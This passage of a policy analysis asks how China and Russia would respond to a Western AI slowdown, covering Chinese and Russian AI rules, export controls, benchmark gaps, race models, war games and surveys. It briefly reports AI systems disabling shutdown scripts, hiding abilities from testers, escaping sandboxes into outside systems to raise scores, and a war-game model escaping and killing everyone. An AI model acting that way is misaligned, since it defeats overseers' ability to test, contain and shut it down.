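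The text draws more clearly on American AI accidents than on American proposals. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from testers. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee names no company, but this last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

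Alongside these warnings, the committee calls innovation in AI the "first priority" and proposes sandboxes in which companies can try new products with room for error. The framework doesn't limit AI capabilities or the pace of development. Zhao points out that it includes guidance for developers to check safety during training, but that the whole framework is only guidance. The committee also lists foreign export controls, which make up half of Amodei's plan, among the risks to AI safety because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

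China is moving towards firmer rules for AI agents. Under guidelines from May 2026, two months before "Pacing the Frontier", developers should improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and leave final decisions with the user. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. By September regulators also had a domestic case to worry about, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. A strict standard for agents' behaviour could delay the sale of some agents, but it would not limit how capable they become.

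Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks people who read only Beijing's dismissive replies to Amodei miss how much regulation the government was already planning. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

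### What China borrowed from Western rules

The clearest documented borrowing from the EU AI Act is in a Chinese model AI law that has no legal force. About 20 scholars and experts, working on a government-funded project under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published its second version in April 2024. They said in the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* that the EU's sorting of AI by risk and its treatment of open-source AI had inspired them "to some extent". They had also consulted American and British policies.

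The model law's drafters adapted what they took from the EU, replacing its several levels of risk with a single "negative list" of sensitive uses that carry extra duties, according to IAPP's *Navigating AI's uncharted waters*. Another group of Chinese experts proposed regulating only "key AI". One member of that group, surnamed Cheng, complained to Global Times that the EU was using its rules to gain bargaining power abroad. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* confirms that the academic drafts have no legal effect.

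Such borrowing is routine in Chinese rule-making. Sheehan found that Chinese academics, companies and state media took up and adapted ideas from American debates, such as New York City's requirements for algorithmic transparency. A Western rule can influence Chinese policy without an agreement between governments. Borrowing a legal category is easier than accepting a slowdown, though, and the model law's drafters say that promoting AI is one of its main aims.

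The most exact match with a Western rule is the computing threshold in China's draft export controls, which cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 order on AI, and California uses it in its law on frontier models. China's commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models that may pose systemic risks.

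### Export controls on Chinese AI

The commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October. They proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and required exporters to register transfers immediately. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, such as its weights or source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

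- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

China would ban some exports outright. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists certain tools that write malicious code, as well as high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems.

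The ministry justified the draft on safety grounds. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson says it would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the controls restrict who may receive Chinese technology and don't limit what Chinese companies may build. A company could train a 10-trillion-parameter model in Shanghai without applying for an export licence, and Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

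The draft could slow Chinese developers indirectly by making it harder for them to earn money abroad. But it exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk says gives companies an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final.

Chinese officials had been discussing them for months, so the controls were not a reply to Amodei. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 7 July that officials had met AI companies about licences for advanced models. This was three weeks before "Pacing the Frontier" and less than four weeks after the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's most capable models. If China was responding to a Western act, it was more likely the American block, a similar restriction, than any proposal to slow down.

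China may also have had other motives for the new rules. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, but Chinese authorities forced the two to abandon the deal. ChinaTalk notes that similar takeovers would need an export licence under the new rules. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was. The ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, called the draft a regular revision aimed at no particular country. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, which suggests that trade and industrial advantage mattered at least as much as AI safety.

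### Russia's law on foundation models

Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved a bill to regulate AI at first reading on 7 July 2026 and passed it the next day, according to RIA Novosti's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ в России* (2026). Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had asked for the law in the spring, 72news reports, so the request predates both the July letter and Amodei's essays.

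The law covers models with at least a billion parameters that can perform intellectual tasks at a human level or above. The threshold is low, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. It creates two favoured categories:

- A sovereign model comes from a Russian company that controls it at every stage, can reproduce it and runs it in Russian data centres.
- A national model also comes from a Russian company but may include foreign components under an open licence.

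Models in both categories must conform to Russian law and to "traditional spiritual and moral values". In return, their developers can receive state support and train on government data. The government may require sensitive sectors to use only these models, although existing systems that keep their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, and the requirements for the two categories follow in March 2027.

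The law includes no limit on training or capability. At first reading, the bill let the government set requirements for preventing risks, according to RIA Novosti's earlier report, and ministers could in theory use that power to restrict a dangerous model. Everything else in the law encourages Russian companies to build more. Its restrictions fall mainly on foreign models, and Moscow would have had reason to adopt them regardless of what Western scientists proposed, because it fears depending on technology that foreigners can switch off.

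Putin's plan to extend the national AI strategy to 2036 continues this policy. According to TASS, he wants AI in every sector of the economy, partly because Russia has too few workers. A government that hopes AI will make up for a shrinking workforce would see a long pause as harmful to its economy.

### What the militaries bought and used

Chinese procurement records show what the PLA tried to buy, but only through contracts that it chose to publish. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy analysed these records in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), published by the same American research centre as Bresnick's study of Chinese military journals. They identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles or for analysing intelligence. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than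 $1.6 billion a year on AI.

A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covers the period of the pause letter. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations. Most of those with at least two contracts were private companies or other newcomers rather than traditional state defence suppliers. A pause in civilian AI that slowed such companies could therefore also slow the PLA.

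The PLA clearly kept buying AI after March 2023, but it is much harder to tell whether the letter led it to buy more. The two studies used different methods and covered different periods, so the larger number in the second does not measure growth. Armies also plan purchases long in advance, and neither sample includes secret contracts. Most importantly, the PLA had no pause to exploit because Western developers did not pause.

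The evidence on exports of autonomous weapons is weaker. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Esper had an interest in portraying China as reckless, and an advertisement does not prove that a weapon works. If he was right, Chinese companies were offering such weapons a year after China had proposed banning their use, although the proposal defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover many of them.

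In October 2026 China announced new export controls on drone-related items, effective from 18 November. Akin notes that the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which oversees weapons procurement for the PLA, joined the civilian agencies in issuing them. The controls came after the slowdown proposals, but they limit what foreigners can obtain and do not restrict the PLA's own use.

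In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said Russia was using an attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with AI. It reported finding an American Nvidia computing module on a Chinese-made board in the drone's wreckage. Ukraine has an interest in this claim being believed, and wreckage can show what a drone was able to do but not whether a Russian soldier approved its target.

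Electronic jamming is enough to explain such weapons. When jamming cuts the link to the operator, an ordinary remote-controlled drone is lost, while one that can recognise a target may still hit it. Ukraine has developed drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target for the same reason. Both armies would probably have developed these weapons even if nobody had proposed a pause.

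### How far Chinese models are behind

If China exploited Western restraint, its models should catch up faster while Western companies hold back. Checking this requires a reliable measure of the gap, and the most dramatic published figure, which Hajdari attributed to Stanford's AI Index, is probably wrong. By that figure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 points in March 2026.

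The index expresses the 39 points as a lead of 2.7 per cent, which puts the Chinese model's score at about 39 ÷ 0.027, or 1,440. Scores of that size fit Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The 2025 edition of the index used Arena for the same comparison. On its scale, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model depends on the difference *d* between the ratings:

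chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 39-point lead wins about 56 per cent of comparisons, a small but real advantage. With a 1,300-point lead, the American model would have won 99.94 per cent, and the Chinese model about one comparison in 1,800. The 2025 edition put the American lead at 9.3 per cent in January 2024, or roughly 100 points. A gap thirteen times as large only eight months earlier is not credible. Somebody probably mistook one model's rating of 1,300 for the difference between two models' ratings.

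The same edition put the lead at 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead was 2.7 per cent in March 2026, which suggests that most of the catching up on Arena happened before 2025 and that the gap then stopped shrinking.

Later estimates use other measures. *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE, reports how independent evaluators ranked model families on composite benchmarks, and RANE looked at hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

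| Source | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Probably users' preferences between answers | American lead of 2.7% |
| RANE | July 2026 | Finding software vulnerabilities | China's GLM 5.2 almost level with Anthropic's Mythos |
| Independent evaluators, cited by AKE | July 2026 | Composite benchmarks | Kimi K3 third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI |
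| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese | Six to seven months behind |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmarks, best open-weight model against best public closed one | About three months behind |

The results differ partly because people can prefer a model's answers even when the model is worse at hacking. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If an American company withheld a finished model for safety reasons, Chinese models would appear to catch up without having improved.

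### OpenAI's halt as a test

No Western government or group of companies has carried out a pause of the kind proposed in 2023. The nearest case is a halt by one company, OpenAI, which stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. In late September the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

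Eleven days was too short for these events to test the three predictions about rivals, which were that Chinese companies would speed up, stop as well, or carry on as before. It is about an eighth of the three-month gap that Raschka measured, and too short to change a model's position on any benchmark in the table. A Chinese laboratory could not have planned and trained a major model in that time to take advantage of the events.

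The halt also lacked the invitation that Osgood's method requires. OpenAI stopped to fix a failure of its own containment and did not ask China or anyone else to do the same.

Official Chinese reactions to the halt are hard to identify. Guo Jiakun gave his two answers about the slowdown five and six days before the halt began, so he cannot have been reacting to it. Xi was in Washington during the halt and asked for AI to stay under human control, but he had asked for the same thing in July, and the published accounts of his talks do not connect the request to OpenAI. Alibaba's plan for much larger models also dates from September, but a company does not decide on models of that size in a few days.

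The shelved model could matter more. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new top model than originally planned, as did Chinese developers who wanted to learn from the new model's outputs. Any effect on the Chinese developers' progress would be hard to see, because other American companies kept releasing models.

### Why chip controls make the effects hard to measure

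Even a longer pause would be hard to study while the United States keeps changing its chip controls, because their effects could be confused with those of the pause. The controls began before the first pause letter, and Washington tightened them while American executives were calling for a slowdown. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese laboratories could rent such chips abroad without importing them.

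The rule could make China appear to reciprocate American restraint. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that happened in 2027 while American companies were also deliberately slowing down, an observer could easily mistake Moonshot's chip shortage for a Chinese decision to do the same. Chips were already scarce before the rule. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* explains that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users and train their next models at the same time.

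Controls could also cause a surge in Chinese investment that looks like an attempt to exploit a Western slowdown. Charles Sun argues that they push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which local governments subsidise. A development zone in Beijing, for example, refunds 40 per cent of computing costs for companies that use Chinese chips and 30 per cent for others. Companies that depend on this support have more reason to pursue the state's goals, including catching up with American models.

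Sun's argument is plausible but hard to quantify. It comes from his own theory about Chinese business, and he accepts that it would fail if domestic chips became too weak to train competitive models. He also leaves open whether companies distil American models because of subsidies or because the models are easy to access.

Comparing Chinese companies could separate the two effects. The November rule should hurt companies that rent chips abroad much more than those that train on Chinese chips at home. If only the companies renting abroad slowed down, the shortage would be the likely cause. If both groups slowed down, and those using Chinese chips had enough to continue, a government order or a voluntary decision would be a better explanation. The strongest evidence of reciprocity would be a Chinese company holding back a finished, profitable model while its American rivals did the same.

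## What models, war games and surveys suggest about rivals' reactions

No Western pause has lasted long enough to show how China or Russia would react, so researchers have modelled the AI race mathematically, run war games and surveyed opinion in China. The models are useful mainly for identifying where people disagree about a pause. The war games and surveys are weaker evidence about Beijing than they look, and almost none of this work concerns Russia.

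### Two versions of the same game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much a government values each result, in invented units.

| Its own choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both governments would rather pause together than race together, and both dread pausing alone. That leaves the value of racing while the rival pauses.

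A government might put it at 3 if it thought that its own racing could end in a disaster at home. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when

4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

This government wants to pause, but only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If both sides expect the same outcome, whether a pause or a race, they bring it about.

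Now suppose the government values racing alone at 5, because it expects to dominate the other country afterwards. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however likely the rival is to pause. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paused.

Much of the dispute over a pause is about which of these games the governments are in. When Trump says "Whoever wins AI wins", he is describing a payoff of 5. People who expect superintelligence to escape from whoever builds it are describing a payoff of 3 or less. The two camps could agree on what China is likely to do and still disagree about pausing. The Pentagon's John Sherman said in 2023 that adversaries were not going to stop, which is a claim about *p* and fits either game. One government with a payoff of 5 is enough to prevent a pause, because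 its rival will expect it to race and will do better by racing too.

Verification works differently in the two games. In the coordination game, inspectors only have to show each side that the other has stopped, which pushes *p* above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't change a government's decision, because it still gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing when its rival has paused. Inspection helps in that game only if cheating has consequences. If the rival detects cheating with probability *d* and immediately starts racing again, the expected payoff from cheating is 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which falls below 4 once *d* exceeds one third. In practice, a country that has paused would need time to restart.

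A lead also makes pausing less risky. If a country is far enough ahead that pausing alone has a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the probability it must assign to its rival also pausing in the coordination game falls from two thirds to one half. This is roughly Amodei's argument for a large American lead, though the chip controls he wants to maintain that lead may make Beijing less willing to pause.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

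The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), was published ten years before the pause letter. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, every team suffers a disaster.

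A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − *µ*/(*en*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Adding teams or enmity raises the risk. A larger *µ* lowers it, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

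| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the race is, surprisingly, safest when teams cannot tell how close it is. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to cut safety that far.

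The information in the model is about how capable a rival is, not whether it has kept a promise, and the teams have no way to make promises. The result is therefore a better argument against publicising how narrow the American lead is than against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

The model is also limited as an account of a pause because no team can stop and one always wins. Some of its results also have exceptions. For example, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

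### Models that include a pause or slowdown

Some later models almost assume their pessimistic result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The definition leaves out the danger of an accident, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure in this model, as it does in the game with a 5 in the table.

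Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave the question open. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking at most important tasks. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Whichever gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

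(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in a coordination game if *c* is the larger side. Say that AGI is worth 10 to the first country and 4 to the second, and that the cautious country still has a 25% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.25 × 6, or 1.5. A government that puts the shared danger above 1.5 could live with a mutual slowdown, and one that puts it lower would accelerate.

In this model, a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does, because its own caution would no longer make it safer. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, though they acknowledge that two might be more dangerous. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which is doubtful for Washington and Beijing.

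*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result, partly because it drops the assumption that a country's own caution is useless once its rival races. In its model, each country that races creates a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a country that pauses adds none. Governments that fear catastrophe enough will pause even if their rival races, those that fear it somewhat less will pause only if they trust each other, and those that fear it little will race.

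In another of the model's outcomes, one country pauses because it is frightened and ahead, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and Western opponents of a pause would recognise it.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing, citing the 2023 pause letter and opinion polls, among other things. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter. American polls are also poor evidence of how Chinese leaders judge the danger. Their model shows what those leaders would have to believe for a pause to make sense to them, but not whether they believe it.

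Another RAND report, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that governments need a shared danger before they cooperate. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike to the report's game made competition worse. Cooperation became possible when the game included shared existential risks.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leader that is six months ahead and stops while its rival keeps going. The rival needs 12 months to catch up because it had been getting most of its progress from copying the leader and gradually runs out of things to copy. The result is consistent with the AI Futures Project's argument that American pacing would slow China too, but it is not independent evidence, because Gan took both figures from that organisation's scenario and then fitted the copying rate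 to them.

Gan also models a pause that both countries agree to. Computers keep improving during the pause while AI models do not, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could reach the level at which models were paused. In Gan's example, the time available to respond to cheating therefore shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Once it falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. The pause would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement would not be viable at all if monitoring cost twice as much.

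Gan calls the numbers illustrative, so a treaty shouldn't rely on the 18.9-month figure, but the argument behind them doesn't depend on exact values. A country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip controls might therefore give an agreement more time, even though Beijing resents them and they make the agreement harder to reach.

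Russia hardly appears in these models. The Kremlin rejected the pause proposed in 2023 and said it wanted to use AI in its economy, even though a country far behind the leaders has little chance of winning a race to AGI and might be expected to welcome a pause. An extended version of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues allows for this motive, because countries in it also benefit from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI.

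### War games

In a war game, people play the governments. A moderator describes a crisis, the players choose what to do, and the moderator works out the consequences.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising in Paris. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part, with teams for the United States and China. The American team blocked all chip exports to China early on, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Neither side trusted the other, and both put their resources into more capable AI and neglected safety. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

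The game began with imposed restraint, and the American team never offered any restraint of its own, so the game did not test how China would respond to Western self-restraint. The designers think very powerful AI is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous, and TIME notes that they built this view into the rules. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That is a reasonable aim for a training exercise, but it makes the ending useless as a forecast.

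*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different scenario, which RAND ran six times. Players advised the American president after learning that the Chinese Communist Party had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company said it had reached AGI and asked the government for help. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

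As in the two versions of the simple game, the players' advice followed from how much they thought winning was worth. But the exercise provides no evidence about what China would choose, because the organisers wrote China's moves in advance.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that White House officials began planning for AGI in 2022 and ran exercises in which they played both the United States and China to see how a race might develop. The defence, state, energy and commerce departments took part. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

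Even in a game about a pause, a player's choice would be weak evidence of what a real government would do. Someone playing Xi has none of his intelligence reports and will not lose power if the decision goes wrong. People also tend to play China as they already imagine it. Much also depends on the starting position, which the designer sets. A Chinese team that expects to lose the race has more reason to accept a pause than one that expects to win. War games are better at revealing problems that planners had missed, such as how a government would check a company's claim to have built AGI, which came up in the RAND exercises.

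### The survey of 566 people

Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who had signed the pause letter, was also the first to survey Chinese opinion on it at any length. In an anonymous online questionnaire, he and three colleagues asked whether people supported a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports the answers of the 566 people who had responded by 4 April 2023. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

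| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause above GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large AI models | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Unexplained | 6.88% | 39 |

Some form of pause had the support of 33.04% of respondents, slightly more than the 30.57% who rejected it outright. The figure of 27.39% is misleading on its own because it makes almost three-quarters of respondents appear to oppose a pause. Those who thought a pause would be ineffective may have liked the idea but doubted that anyone would obey, and some respondents did call a true stop impossible.

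These percentages can't be generalized to the Chinese population. Zeng and his colleagues published neither their recruitment method nor the exact wording of the question. The participants were unusually well informed, since more than nine in ten already knew about large AI models only four months after ChatGPT appeared. Supporting the pause would also have been easy for them, because it would have affected American laboratories first.

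Respondents agreed much more about mandatory rules, with 90.81% saying that every large model used in public services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause but 81.43% wanted the mandatory framework. Judging by these percentages, the group may have been as small as 70 people. Their preference resembles Beijing's next step, which was to write rules for AI services but not for training.

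### Later surveys

A year later Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, put a similar question to 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, whom they recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid a small sum each. They asked whether the students would support a worldwide halt of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, and 35.16% agreed while 43.29% disagreed. In American polls from 2023, 51% to 61% of adults supported a pause.

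More than 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. But only 17.32% thought AI could threaten the human race. Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think the authorities want, and the students had to give their WeChat account names to get paid. The questions on regulation and cooperation were the most political, and the answers to both matched official policy. The pause question was less sensitive, so those answers may be more honest.

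Polls of the wider public ask about AI in general and find a lot of optimism:

- Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans, according to Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*.
- A University College London survey found that less than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, South China Morning Post reported in 2026.
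- In September 2026 the state news agency publicised a survey in which 69% of Chinese people thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that practical benefits and legal safeguards might explain the result.

Qian doubts that this optimism reflects enthusiasm. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers at Chinese state enterprises had lost their jobs as the government closed or merged uncompetitive factories. Qian thinks people learned from this to see upheaval as inevitable and adaptation as the only permitted response. Someone who expects AI to take their job may therefore praise it and start learning to use it. This interpretation is hard to test with a poll, but it is a good reason not to read a high score as public demand for an AI race.

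None of these surveys seems to have included a question about what China should do if the West paused and China had the chance to catch up. A student who supports a worldwide pause might still want China to carry on if only the Americans stopped. The surveys therefore don't help predict whether China would exploit Western restraint, reciprocate it or ignore it.

### Chinese scientists who signed Western statements

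MIRI notes that Zeng also signed the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk. That statement, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It included no request to slow down, so a signature shows only agreement about the danger.

People signed the pause letter for different reasons. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* interviewed signers in mainland China and Hong Kong. A signer named Cai thought AI was advancing so fast that people had only "a couple of years" before it outgrew them. Another, named Zhang, wanted better coordination between the big companies and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong wanted universities to have time to rethink homework and exams.

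Support for slowing down has also appeared in the state press. In February 2026 Zeng discussed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Macau Post Daily's version, *Superintelligence development*, argues that countries with advanced AI, which would include China, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence while there are no rules.

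The interview came seven months before China Daily attacked the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for. As in 2023, the state press was friendlier to a proposal that did not single out China. Zeng also helps to lead China's AI safety institute, so officials can easily hear these views. But scientists who sign foreign letters are a self-selected group, and others with equal access to officials may be telling them to hurry.

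### What opinion can show about policy in a one-party state

Public opinion doesn't decide AI policy even in a democracy. A majority of Americans supported a pause in 2023, but their government did not impose one. Public opinion has less influence in China, because voters cannot remove the party and the party controls the newspapers that help form their opinions. When Xinhua publicizes a poll about optimism, it may be trying to influence its readers' views as much as report them.

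Public opinion can still limit what China's leadership does. In an Edelman survey reported by CNN and cited by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 39% of Americans. A government with that much trust could probably announce or refuse a pause without much protest. Mass unemployment would test that trust more seriously and give the party a reason to slow the use of AI in offices and factories, but not necessarily the training of new models.

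Texts approved by the Chinese Communist Party are better evidence than polls. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

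Chinese companies seem less worried. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies increasingly expect AI to match people but not far surpass them. If officials share that expectation, they will worry little about losing control and a lot about falling behind, and the models predict a race under those conditions.

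## What earlier cases of one-sided arms restraint show

In three Cold War cases, one superpower limited its own weapons before the other agreed to, and archives or witnesses later revealed some of what the other side was thinking. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly built more. When the United States made nuclear withdrawals in 1991, the Soviet Union responded within days with withdrawals of its own. Moscow halted nuclear tests in 1958 and Washington and London followed, but the halt collapsed in 1961. All three cases involve Washington and Moscow, so they are a weaker guide to how Beijing would respond.

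### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years, with American and foreign journalists watching. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere.

The Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal but dropped its opposition in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of inspections from the British draft. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. That August the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres and complained that the visit was superficial.

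By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to cheat. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, many of them nominally civilian. At least seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

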